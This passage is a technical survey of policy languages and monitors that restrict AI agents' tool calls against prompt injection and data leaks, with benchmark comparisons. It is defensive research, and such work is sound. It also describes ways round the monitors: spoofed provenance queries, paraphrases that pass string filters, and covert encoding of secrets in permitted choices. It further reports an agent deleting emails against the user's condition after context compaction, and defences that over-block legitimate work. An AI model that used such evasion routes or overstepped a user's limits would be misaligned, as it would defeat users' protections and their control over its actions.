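A rule has up to five clauses:

| Clause | Meaning |
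|---|---|
| `SOURCE` | A table the data comes from. With `REQUIRED`, every new row must come from at least one row of this table |
| `SINK` | The table that receives the new row |
| `DIMENSION` | Other tables the rule may consult, such as a list of users, even if the data doesn't come from them |
| `CONSTRAINT` | The condition that must hold |
| `ON FAIL` | The response to a violation, such as dropping the row or cancelling the query |

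Software builds the check into the query, which hardly slows the query down. In one test with 1,000 updates, 30% of them illegal, the rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both classified every update correctly, but the rule was about a hundred times faster.

### Tool calls as rows

The original system checks one database query at a time. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents by giving each tool one table for its inputs and one for its outputs. When the agent proposes `send_money("Ann", 40)`, the harness treats the call as a new row for the table `SendMoneyInput` and checks the rules before the tool runs. The agent's final answer also goes into a table, so a rule can check what the agent tells the user, which a monitor with access only to tool calls can't do.

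For "Refund the person who sent me money last week," one rule could cover the payment:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED ListTransactionsOutput P
SINK SendMoneyInput M
CONSTRAINT P.direction = 'in'
       AND P.date BETWEEN '2026-11-30' AND '2026-12-06'
       AND M.recipient = P.name
       AND M.amount = P.amount
ON FAIL RETRY('Refund a payment that arrived last week. Take
               the name and the amount from the same row.')
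```

The rule assumes that the output table has one row per payment and that each row includes the payment's date. The conditions on `P` all apply to the same row, so the name and the amount must come from one payment, as in the Rego policy for this request. Unless a second rule requires the table of completed payments to be empty, the agent could still refund Ann twice, because her row matches each time.

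The main difference from Rego lies in what happens after a refusal.

### Retrying with a query

A database can track data through its own queries but not through a language model. When the agent proposes a payment, the name and amount come with no record of their source, so the harness has to infer it by looking for a matching row.

If no row matches, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the failed condition, the message from the `RETRY` clause and the names of the tables it should take the values from. It then has to write the call as a query:

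```
INSERT INTO SendMoneyInput (recipient, amount)
SELECT name, amount
FROM ListTransactionsOutput
WHERE name = 'Ann' AND direction = 'in';
```

This query makes the origin of both values explicit. The database works out the provenance and checks the rule again. If the new row passes, the harness calls `send_money` with that row's values. The agent keeps its earlier work and revises only the rejected call.

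The rule still needs its equalities, because provenance shows which rows contributed but not which column each value came from. A hijacked agent could write `SELECT '9931', amount`, and the provenance would still point to Ann's payment. Summers lists three ways in which an agent can get an expense wrong: inventing a receipt, copying the wrong column, and combining columns from different receipts. In the refund rule, `REQUIRED` prevents an invented payment, the equalities prevent a wrong column, and applying them to a single row prevents the agent from combining columns from different payments.

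The version that Summers and colleagues tested on AgentDyn was often coarser than this. Most of its output tables have a single column that holds the tool's whole output as text. A rule can split that text into fields, but the examples given to the policy generator only check whether a value occurs anywhere in it. Such a refund rule would accept account 9931, because the output includes the stranger's payment message. A judge model also checks the source text and rejects values that an injection planted there, so protection against this theft would again depend on a model.

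### How a model writes the rules

The policy generator is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For AgentDyn, a model first extracts the facts from the request and stores them in a one-row table. For "Please buy a smart watch for me," that row holds the action, the product, who it is for, and a dummy value that matches no real address or account. The generator then receives the request, this row, the layout of every tool's tables, an explanation of the rule language and some worked examples, but no tool results.

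Summers and colleagues had the model write rules for ten tasks, curated them by hand, and reused a varied selection as the examples, with 6 to 12 per benchmark. The model then wrote the rules for the remaining tasks, and the researchers checked its output against the task and the benchmark's requirements.

They report no error counts, which is the main gap in this test. They acknowledge that some rules may be too strict, too loose or irrelevant, and that others may be missing. The generator's long prompt probably reflects mistakes they ran into. It warns against tying search terms to the user's exact words, because an agent has to try several searches. It also warns against treating local folders as places where data could leak, because that could block a legitimate upload. A third warning is about the `cc` field of an email, where a rule fails to compile and causes the system to block every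 email.

The paper prints the six rules for the smart watch. Five of them ban a tool outright, which an allowlist could also do. The banned tools visit web pages, submit web forms, send email, transfer money and change the account password. Only the sixth rule, for the shopping cart, concerns where a value came from. It requires the product number to appear in the output of a product search that also contains the words "smart watch".

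Three of the six rules contradict the prompt's instructions. Two ban web browsing, which the instructions rule out when the request names no website, since the agent may need to follow links. These bans could block a legitimate step, such as fetching a discount code. The third guards the shopping cart, which the instructions leave unguarded. This rule is useful because one of AgentDyn's attacks is meant to make the agent buy a different product, and none of the other five rules would stop that.

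Even the cart rule's condition is looser than its retry message. The message excludes product numbers that appear only in an injected review, but the condition accepts any number in the search output, including one from a review. The judge model therefore has to catch these cases as well.

### Nine rival defences on AgentDyn

AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, has 60 tasks covering shopping, GitHub and daily life, with an average of 33 tools available. Every task requires the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow at least one helpful instruction from someone other than the user. To refund an order, for example, the agent has to fetch a one-time code from the inbox, which may also contain an attacker's email. A defence that ignores all instructions in tool results will fail these tasks.

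Li and colleagues tested nine defences on the benchmark's 560 attack cases, and Summers and colleagues later used the same nine as rivals. These are their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| Repeating the request after each tool result | 49.1% | 23.9% |
| Spotlighting, which marks tool results as untrusted | 52.6% | 16.9% |
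| Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| PIGuard, an injection detector | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter, a model-selected tool list | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT, a plan that a second model may relax | 33.0% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The detectors often mistake helpful instructions for attacks. Tool Filter removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start but become necessary later. Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools. Its errors accumulate over a long task until it blocks almost everything useful.

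Summers and colleagues ran the same nine defences with the open model Qwen3 235B. Six again stopped most attacks, but the agent completed few tasks. With the other three, Spotlighting, Prompt Guard 2 and repeating the request, the rates of successful attacks and completed tasks were both close to those with no defence. With Data Flow Control, the agent completed 61% of the tasks and no attack succeeded.

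The two papers' figures can't be combined. Undefended Qwen3 235B completed 10.7% of the tasks under attack in Li and colleagues' test, but about 54% in the later paper's test, as inferred from the reported gain. The model versions or the harness probably differed.

The comparison also favours Data Flow Control for reasons that have little to do with its language. A much stronger model than Qwen3 wrote the Data Flow Control rules using examples from the same benchmark, and people who knew the benchmark checked them. Progent could express the five flat bans for the smart watch, so it might have done much better with rules prepared in the same way.

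The zero came from provenance rules combined with another kind of rule. Some AgentDyn attacks sit in the same document as information the agent needs, so there is no clean source to require. For these, Summers and colleagues added a general rule that has a model check whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. All the attacks used one well-known template, which such a check should recognise easily, and none targeted the check itself. The tests don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without the check.

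### Separating the rules from the retry messages

Another test on AgentDyn separated the effect of the rules from that of the feedback. Summers and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only the response to a violation. Attack success fell to about 0% in every version, but the number of completed tasks varied widely.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no defence |
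|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Say only that the call broke a security policy | −10.5 points |
| Explain the violation and how to correct it | +6.5 points |

The rules therefore account for the security, while the specific messages raised task completion by 17 points compared with the generic message. FORGE's explanations seem to have helped on the airline tasks for a similar reason.

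The messages do more than explain the rule, though. For the smart watch, each one also lists next steps, such as searching the catalogue, adding the watch to the cart and checking out. Opus 4.8 wrote this advice, and a weaker model received it just as it was going wrong. Some of the 17 points may come from the better model's guidance, which could accompany a refusal in any target language. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of having to write the retry as a query, so the benefit of making the origin explicit is unknown.

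Success fell sharply when breaking a rule ended the run, which suggests that about two thirds of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded broke a rule at some point. In some of them, the agent had started to follow an attack. In others, a faulty rule may have blocked a harmless call, and the retry message helped the agent find a way around it. Counting the harmless calls that were blocked would have shown how often the translation was too strict.

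### Results on four benchmarks

Summers and colleagues also tested Data Flow Control on four benchmarks, using five open models. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was between 30% and 74% with no defence, depending on the benchmark, and between 0.2% and 14% with Data Flow Control.

| Benchmark | Cases | Change in attack success | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, workspace tasks | 560 | −23.7 points | +12.7 points |
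| AgentDyn | 560 | −40.9 points | +6.5 points |
| AgentLeak | 2,000 | −66.9 points | not measured |
| WildClawBench, safety tasks | 10 | −25 points | +8 points |

The AgentDojo and AgentDyn cases all contain an attack. An agent that resists the attack is more likely to finish its real task, so part of the gain in task success comes from better security. These figures don't show how much useful work the rules would prevent when there is no attack. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 was already close to perfect without a defence, and it completed fewer tasks with the rules because some were too strict.

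WildClawBench tests a coding agent, for instance by asking it to upload a file that contains a secret key. The test covered only ten tasks, and the researchers decided by hand which parts counted as useful work and which as safety. Kimi K2.5 couldn't operate the software at all, and Qwen3 235B completed less useful work with the rules than without them.

The leading closed models are missing because no attack of this kind succeeded against them, even without a defence. Opus 4.8 identified one AgentDyn attack as a classic prompt injection. For these models, any benefit from the rules would have to come from stopping stronger attacks or the agent's own mistakes, and these benchmarks test little of either.

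### AgentLeak: matching text

The largest drop, on AgentLeak, provides the least evidence for tracking data flows. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios in which agents handle medical, financial, legal or company records. A typical record has 29 fields, of which the task needs three, and revealing any other field counts as a leak. Half of the scenarios involve no attacker, so a large part of the "attack success" is agents revealing fields the task doesn't need.

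In the first healthcare task, the user asks for a summary of Allison Hill's recent visit, but the record in the agent's prompt contains other people's names. The generator saw the record this time, and its rule lists 13 of the 14 fields, all except the visit date. The system blocks the agent's answer if it contains any of the listed values.

This rule compares strings, so it would block "Generalized Anxiety Disorder" but allow "she is being treated for anxiety". The record stores the birth date as 1995-06-16, so "16 June 1995" would pass. It stores the medications as one long string, so naming a single medication would also pass. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, 82% of the detected leaks were rewordings of this kind, which a search for markers or standard formats had missed.

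Yet the measured leaks fell by 66.9 points. Perhaps the newer models mostly copied values word for word, or the retry message led them to leave out private details. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. An agent that refused every request would also have scored perfectly, because this test didn't measure task success.

Simpler filters achieve similar reductions. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a filter that removes private data from the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1%. In 120 scenarios, a second filter, on the messages and shared memory between agents, reduced leaks inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

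Tables help when a rule depends on whose data it is. In another AgentLeak example from Summers and colleagues, the answer may include a social security number only if it belongs to the patient named in the request. The rule can check this because the number's owner is recorded in the same row. A filter that recognises only the number's format would have to block the named patient's number too.

The weakness is in rules that forbid an origin. If a rule forbids data from the lab file, the harness still allows a paraphrase of that data, because the paraphrase doesn't match any text in the file. FIDES would catch the paraphrase, because its labels don't depend on matching text. Rules that require a value to come from a certain row are safer, since the harness blocks the call if it can't find that row.

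For the results request, in which Bob must not see the lab results that go to Dr Lee, the rule could instead ask a model, as one WildClawBench rule does to look for secret keys:

```
SINK CreateEventInput E
CONSTRAINT llm_bool('Free of health information: ' || E.note)
ON FAIL RETRY('Invite Bob without mentioning health.')
```

This is the same kind of check as Sapien's `verify_with_ai`, with the same strengths and weaknesses, and it makes no use of provenance.

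## Which requests each language can express

Data Flow Control can keep a paraphrase of the lab results out of Bob's invitation only if a model checks whether the note mentions health. FIDES doesn't need this check, but it has no rule for "delete nothing." The best language for a request therefore depends on what the user wants to limit.

### What people want to limit

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity breaks a transfer of information into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of the transfer, such as confidentiality. A transfer respects privacy if all five fit the norms of the setting. For example, a family doctor follows those norms when sending test results to a specialist in confidence, but would break them by sending the same results to the patient's employer,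 even though only the recipient is different.

The results request, in which Dr Lee gets a summary of the lab results and Bob gets only a lunch invitation, fits this scheme well. The user is both the sender and the subject, Dr Lee is an acceptable recipient and Bob is not. The user leaves the condition unstated but presumably expects Dr Lee to keep the summary confidential. A monitor on the agent's tools can't enforce that after the email is sent. The theory has little bearing on "delete nothing," because the harm in deleting a meeting doesn't come from a transfer of information.

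Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied which data people would let an agent share. They asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. They prepared 65 questions covering 21 tools and eight areas of life, such as finance and travel, and each participant answered 20 questions about sharing. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, just this time, not this time or never. A quarter of the questions included data the task didn't need.

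On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the data and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers applied only to the case at hand. They chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. Within travel, the share of "always" answers was 50.8% for a weather service and 17.8% for a cloud drive that held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for all travel data would suit few people, as contextual integrity would predict.

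Participants often shared too much, and when they mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a system that predicted each person's choices correctly 85.1% of the time. But it would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants never wanted to share, and the test excluded every decision that a participant had made for one time only. The system reached 94.4% accuracy when it left about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

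This study covers access to data, not actions such as deleting or paying. Participants answered prepared questions instead of stating their own limits. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often requests to agents limit actions, where data comes from or where it goes.

For the closest count, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract 269 requirements and limits that users stated in 44 real coding-agent sessions. About 36% described something to build, and 14.5% concerned how the agent should work, such as pausing for review. The published rates imply that about one in seven limited what the agent could touch, as in "only modify X and Y." Another category covered tools or sources the agent had to use. No category covered where the agent could send information, perhaps because a coding agent rarely sends anything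 to other people.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants set standing rules for everyday tasks, covering four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Three are actions and one concerns data, but Yan chose them, so they don't show how often users care about each. The four categories are broad, but 5 of the 18 actions in the study's simulated day matched none of them and ran automatically.

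Participants also avoided committing themselves by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they often approved actions that nobody had requested. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. A policy derived from the user's current request might avoid some of these approvals.

### The three requests compared

The table shows the best policy an expert could write for each request in each of the seven cases. A policy is exact if it lets the agent carry out the request in any reasonable way and prevents it from breaking the user's limits. No policy may depend on a model's judgement of a text, because an attacker might fool the model. In the refund column, we assume that only one person paid the user last week. In the results column, we ignore what Bob could infer from the time of the lunch.

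| Case | Calendar request | Refund request | Results request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca and Progent | Too loosely at first; exactly once Progent has added the meetings' identifiers | Too loosely: any payee at first, and repeat payments even after a revision | Too strictly: Bob's note needs fixed wording |
| Cedar and Rego | Exactly, if the harness supplies earlier results | Exactly, if the harness supplies earlier results | Too strictly: fixed wording or a fixed order |
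| Dogwood and FORGE | Exactly, if the rules can read each event separately | Exactly, if the rules can read each payment separately | Too strictly; exactly in FORGE if separate agents handle the email and the invitation |
| Sapien | Exactly | Exactly | Too strictly: fixed wording or a fixed order |
| FIDES | Not expressible | Too loosely if only the decision to pay must be trusted; too strictly if the payment details must be too | Exactly, if the results stay hidden from the planner |
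| CaMeL | Exactly, if the program allows for clashes | Exactly, if the bank's own fields count as trusted | Exactly, with a rule on permitted readers |
| Data Flow Control | Exactly, if each event has its own row | Exactly, with a second rule against repeat payments | Too loosely: a paraphrase gets through |

The refund and results columns differ because a rule can match the values in a refund, which are copied unchanged, but may not match lab results that the agent has paraphrased. Only the labels in FIDES and CaMeL still apply after the agent paraphrases the results.

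CaMeL is the only case with "exactly" in every column, because its program limits the agent's actions and its labels limit where data can go. A developer still has to write its rules in advance, and its fixed program leaves the agent little room to change its plan.

Tiffany and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which CaMeL's disclosure rules could complement Sapien and labels on data sources could inform Sapien's predicates. Sapien could then check a note's label instead of asking a model about its content, and the agent would still plan its own steps.

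In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Android for agents, with rules that already cover both data and actions. Before each sensitive operation, the system checks the data's source, the purpose, the destination, how sensitive the action is, and whether the user has approved it. It also replaces private values with placeholders, so the agent can fill in a home address without reading it.

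### When a limit on recipients needs no tracking

Software doesn't always have to track data to keep it from someone. Suppose that only the people in a set *A* may receive the data. For each sink *s* that the policy permits, let *R*(*s*) be everyone who could read what the agent sends through it, given the rules on its arguments. Rules on tools and arguments are enough if, for every such sink,

*R*(*s*) ⊆ *A*, or *s* accepts no free text.

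In the first case, the agent can write anything, because only permitted people can read it. In the second, the agent has nowhere to write the data. But if one permitted sink accepts free text and reaches someone outside *A*, an argument rule can't reliably distinguish a harmless message from a paraphrase of the secret.

"Send my bank statements to my accountant and nobody else" meets the condition because the policy can permit `send_email` with the accountant's address and block every other sink. The email to Dr Lee meets it in the same way. The invitation doesn't, because it reaches Bob and `create_event` has a free `note` field. Fixing the note as "Lunch?" makes the whole request about the results meet the condition, and then even Progent or Cedar can keep the results out of the note.

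The wording doesn't have to be quite so rigid. A Progent rule can offer the agent a choice:

```
allow  create_event  when { attendee == "bob@home.example",
                            note in ["Lunch?",
                                     "Lunch at the Thai place?",
                                     "Lunch at the usual cafe?",
                                     "Could we make it a bit later?"] }
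```

The policy generator can safely write these notes in place of the user, because it has never read the lab file. But it also hasn't read Bob's messages or the restaurant's opening hours, so it has to guess what the agent will need. If Bob asks whether he can bring a friend, none of the four notes answers him. A longer list would help, but the agent still couldn't hold a conversation with Bob.

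Choices can also carry information without free text. Picking one of four notes conveys up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and picking one of eight starting times conveys up to 3 more. A hijacked agent could use these choices to signal which of 32 ranges a test result falls into, if Bob knew the code. A free note of 40 letters and spaces can carry about 40 × log₂ 27 ≈ 190 bits, enough to state the result in plain words. The condition protects well against mistakes, because a careless agent is very unlikely to encode a blood test in a lunch time. To stop a hijacked agent whose accomplice knows the code, the policy would have to fix the remaining choices too.

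Sinks are easy to overlook. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report and can process the records either locally or through an online service. Using the service discloses the records to it, even though the user might think of this step as part of writing the report. A web search is also a sink, because the search company receives the query. Zhou and Zhang add that a limit on recipients must also apply to any agents the assistant delegates to, and to the tools those agents use.

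Whether a policy can enforce a request can depend on how the request is worded. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Do not send this request" with "Send the question without my number." A policy can enforce the first by blocking the sink. The second requires removing the number from the message before sending it, usually as free text, to someone who is not allowed to have the number. A filter can catch a phone number written in a standard format, but lab results have no standard format for it to match.

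Yang and colleagues tested their system on 579 web requests that they had constructed and people had labelled by intent. In 264 the user wanted something removed before sending, in 113 the user wanted nothing sent, and the other 202 had no such restriction. This mix reflects how the researchers built the set, not what real users ask for. Their system has models rewrite the message and check the result, which doesn't restrict the wording but relies on the models' judgement.

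### What labels miss

Labels fail on different requests. A developer could make FIDES enforce "delete nothing" by blocking `delete_event` under every label, but that rule would effectively be an allowlist, since it would apply whatever the label. Labels also can't express "spend at most 50 dollars," "refund Ann only once" or "ask me first," because none of these requests depends on how secret or trustworthy the data is.

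Tiffany and colleagues criticise label systems for approving any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. For example, FIDES wouldn't stop an agent in a trusted context from deleting a meeting by mistake.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can break such a limit by accident. The researchers asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary, as many agents do. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but after it, a neutral message such as "continue" led the agent to delete emails in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's condition. Repeating the condition after the summary reduced the number from 30 to 13. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model well behind today's best, so the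 rates may be lower for current agents.

FIDES might have blocked these deletions, since strangers' emails make the context untrusted and deleting an email requires a trusted context. But for the same reason, it would also have blocked the deletions after the user approved them. An allowlist handles the request better, because the policy for "suggest which emails to delete" can leave out `delete_email`, and the user's later approval counts as a new request with a new policy. Dogwood or FORGE could enforce the condition within one session if the harness recorded the user's approval as an event.

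In all of these designs, the policy is stored outside the conversation, so summarizing the conversation can't erase it. This matters most for bans. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries dropped 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch, but only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a dropped description from its own files, but those files don't show which ones the user told it to leave alone.

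Labels also give the user little to adjust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let individual users set permissions. In the systems that used labels, users could often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Twelve of the systems surveyed tried to control the agent's whole course of action, and only three dealt solely with data leaks.

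### How the choice of tools changes the result

The verdicts in the table assume the eight tools from the first section. With different tools, the same language may be able to express more or less. Consider three alternatives:

```
refund_payment(payment)   # returns a listed payment to its sender
invite(time, attendee)    # sends an invitation without a note
edit_calendar(changes)    # makes any change, including deletions
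```

If `refund_payment` replaces `send_money`, the agent can no longer send Ann's 40 dollars to account 9931, because `refund_payment` takes the recipient and the amount from the bank's own record, as ELBA's `refund` function does. An allowlist of `list_transactions` and `refund_payment` then prevents the theft that a stateless policy couldn't rule out when the agent had `send_money`. The agent can still issue wrong or repeated refunds, as in ELBA.

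If `invite` replaces `create_event`, the results request meets the condition for argument rules. The agent can invite Bob before or after reading the lab file, and Progent or Cedar only has to restrict the attendee. The user can no longer include a note. This is stricter than allowing a list of approved wordings, but it requires no guessing.

An allowlist that includes the third tool, `edit_calendar`, permits deletions, so "delete nothing" now needs an argument rule. That rule works if `changes` is a structured list in which each entry names its action. If `changes` is program code, the monitor would have to work out what the code does. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the Python tool for every agent, although a handful of tasks might have used it. Their results therefore don't show how well Sapien would control an agent that writes its own programs.

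Yan's software for mapping tools to consequences has the same difficulty. It reads a tool's name, description and input format but not the arguments of each call, so it would have to treat every use of `edit_calendar` as a possible deletion. A user who chose "never" for deletions would also be unable to move a meeting. On 100 unseen tools, the software's main label matched the human reviewers' for 90%, and its full set of labels matched for 69%.

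A monitor can sometimes recover the missing detail at a lower level. The coordinates of an agent's mouse click reveal little about the click's effect. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests a browser sends, and AC4A, which translates an application's operations into the permissions they require. A rule could then block the request that deletes a meeting, whichever button the agent clicked. But someone has to work out what each application's requests mean.

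Narrow tools also have drawbacks, since developers must build and maintain them and the policy generator has more tools to choose from. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that future work could derive narrow tools from broad ones, which might save developers some of that effort.

### What no language decides

Suppose the lab file gives an HbA1c of 9.1 and the agent writes 6.1 in its email to Dr Lee. The agent has used the right tool, file and recipient, in the right order. The false summary has the same label as a true one would, because both come from the lab file. Provenance would show that the file contributed to the email, but not that the agent reported it correctly. None of the seven cases has a fixed rule that decides whether a summary is faithful.

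Code can check some parts of a summary. A Sapien predicate could require every number in the email to appear in the lab file, which would catch the 6.1 unless the file contained that number elsewhere. That check wouldn't catch an email that called the results normal or left out the worst one. Sapien's `verify_with_ai` can then use a model to check whether the summary matches the file, but if the model wrongly approves a false summary, Dr Lee receives it.

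A request can also be ambiguous in a way that no policy should resolve by itself. If the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, Sapien would let the agent answer "reply to Bob" by replying to either one. An attacker could exploit this by writing under the name Bob. Tiffany and colleagues propose that the generator detect such ambiguities and ask the user before it writes the policy. They don't expect a policy to correct the user's mistakes, though. If a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, a correct translation will permit the deletion because the user authorised it.

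The request also doesn't specify which permitted actions need the user's confirmation. According to Tiffany and colleagues, whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on whether the user can undo it and how much risk the user accepts. Other people's choices are a poor guide. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants largely agreed about sharing their music history but split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details.

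## Which languages models translate into reliably

The best policy a language can express for a request is useful only if the policy generator can write it. The generator may fail because it lacks a fact the language requires, or because it has all the facts but writes the wrong rule.

### What the generator has to know

| The generator must know | Languages that need it | Does the request supply it? |
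|---|---|---|
| Which tools the task needs | All except FIDES | Partly: it names the action but rarely the steps for reading data |
| Argument values | Conseca, Progent, Cedar and, for fixed values, the others | Sometimes: "Friday" is enough if the generator has today's date |
| The format of tool results | Rego, Dogwood, Sapien, CaMeL and Data Flow Control | No, though the tool descriptions may |
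| How secret or trustworthy each source is | FIDES and CaMeL | No, a developer has to |
| Who may receive the data | Any language, if the limit concerns recipients | Often by name, seldom by address |

The calendar request contains almost everything a Progent or Cedar rule needs. For the refund request, a Sapien or Rego rule only has to specify where the name and the amount will appear. But the generator then needs the bank's format for names, and a tool description may identify the field without showing whether it holds "Ann" or "LEE, ANN".

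Rules about earlier steps tend to need the most outside knowledge. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the written instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that software could check. Only 26.4% contained everything needed for an enforceable rule. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project and 9.4% on facts about the current task. Among rules about the order of steps or the flow of data, 95% depended on such facts. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until the generator knows which command runs the tests. The study covered standing instructions, so the shares may differ for one-off requests.

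### ToolFence: permissions that can grow

ToolFence lets the first translation be incomplete. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, have a model turn the request and the tool descriptions into a list of capabilities, which are permissions to act, as in PACE. For each argument, the model chooses one of three bindings. The value must match the request or a trusted record, or it must appear in a named field of an earlier tool's result, or the agent may choose it freely. In simplified notation, the refund capability could be:

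```
send_money:  recipient  from list_transactions, field "name"
             amount     from list_transactions, field "amount"
             uses       1
```

The monitor is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and a step can happen only if the places leading to it hold the right tokens. Each capability is a token, and a completed refund uses up its token, so the agent can't pay Ann twice. Tool results go into a separate place and can supply values but can't create capabilities. The monitor checks each argument separately, so a payment that combined Max's name with Ann's 40 dollars would apparently pass, as it would under the simple Sapien policy.

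ToolFence also checks part of the translation. For every capability that changes something, the model has to quote the words in the request that justify it, and ordinary code confirms that the request contains them. This catches permissions the model invented, but not permissions based on a misreading of the request.

If the agent proposes a call that no capability covers, a second model decides whether to grant a new capability. This model receives the request and the kind of source each argument would come from, but not the arguments' values. The monitor then checks the actual call as usual.

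Li and colleagues don't report how often the model writes a wrong capability, but one test suggests how much its omissions matter. On the Agent Security Bench, an agent running the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the generator, completed 44.3% of tasks under attack. Without the second model's grants, it completed 35.8%, fewer than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. Omissions therefore prevented the agent from completing about one task in twelve. Removing the argument bindings instead raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

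Another test presented the monitor with 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. Grants that restricted only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised calls. Adding limits on sources, the stage of the work and the number of uses reduced this to 1.8%, and the monitor accepted every legitimate call. But the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to test those limits, so the result is better evidence of enforcement than of translation. The five unauthorised calls that still passed all came from a task in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord, so no translation of the request could have blocked them.

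### Trident: choosing from an administrator's templates

Trident makes the model's job smaller. An administrator first writes a root policy that covers everything any task may do, and a library of rule templates. The policy model receives the request, the root policy and the tool definitions. It writes a ceiling for the task and a tighter initial policy, both as automata like Sapien's, and picks the templates the task may need. It can narrow a template but can't widen one or write a new one.

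For the refund, an administrator might provide a template that permits one payment of at most 500 dollars to account *θ* if *θ* belongs to someone who has paid the user. When the agent lists the transactions, ordinary code fills in *θ*, so no model writes a rule after reading data. Picking this template is easier than writing an equivalent predicate, but the administrator must have anticipated refunds.

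Before the task starts, a solver checks the model's output. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows in any order, the solver requires

*A*(initial policy) ⊆ *A*(ceiling) ⊆ *A*(root policy).

The solver makes the same comparison for sequences of calls and confirms that the initial policy leaves some way to finish the task. If a check fails, the model receives a counterexample and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. But the solver can't compare the policy with the request, so a ceiling that allows a payment to anyone who has ever paid the user would pass, even if the user meant only people who paid last week.

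*Trident* gives no rate of policy errors either. When a call fits the root policy but not the task policy, the system usually asks the user, so an overly tight policy leads to extra questions. The researchers counted these questions on ReplanInject, their benchmark of 45 tasks, in most of which part of the plan depends on what the agent reads. Depending on the model, Trident asked 0.91 to 1.25 questions per run under attack. At most 8.8% of the questions showed the attacker's call, and most of the others concerned steps the task required. Some of those steps were impossible to foresee, so the question count overstates the number of translation errors.

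The researchers also read the records of 48 failed runs and traced 45 of them to the models that plan and read data. But the policy model could have written overly tight policies without causing many failures, because the experimenters approved every question.

Replacing the administrator's handwritten root policies with generic ones made little difference to these results. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed without attacks fell from 60.7% to 60.0%, and the number of questions per attacked run rose from 0.91 to 1.07.

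### How well models write unfamiliar languages

Models write code far better in common programming languages than in rare ones. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on the same 227 hard programming tasks in nine languages. The models solved 59% to 89% in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages. GitHub had 21.5 million public Python projects at the time and 400 in MoonBit. Further training on the little Gleam and MoonBit code available raised the score to about 15%, a larger gain than from adding examples or documentation to the prompt.

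Those models, including GPT-4o, are now dated, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. According to *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no valid programs on one benchmark in FORM, a little-known symbolic algebra language, when given no documentation.

Documentation seems to be enough when the language is small. ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system, uses a new language for information flow and the order of steps. A rule that requires tests before a commit could look like this:

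```
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.js"
```

Zheng and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.5 the language reference, the project's files and 607 rules in English. The agent wrote code that compiled for every rule, and only two needed a second attempt. The rules are short (74% have at most two clauses), whereas the tasks in MoonBit called for whole functions.

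Small models gain even more from help with syntax. With only brief guidance, the two Qwen models that Zhou and colleagues later trained wrote almost no valid Cedar policies. A prompt with syntax patterns, an outline of the answer and instructions to use the schema's names raised the valid share to 45% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

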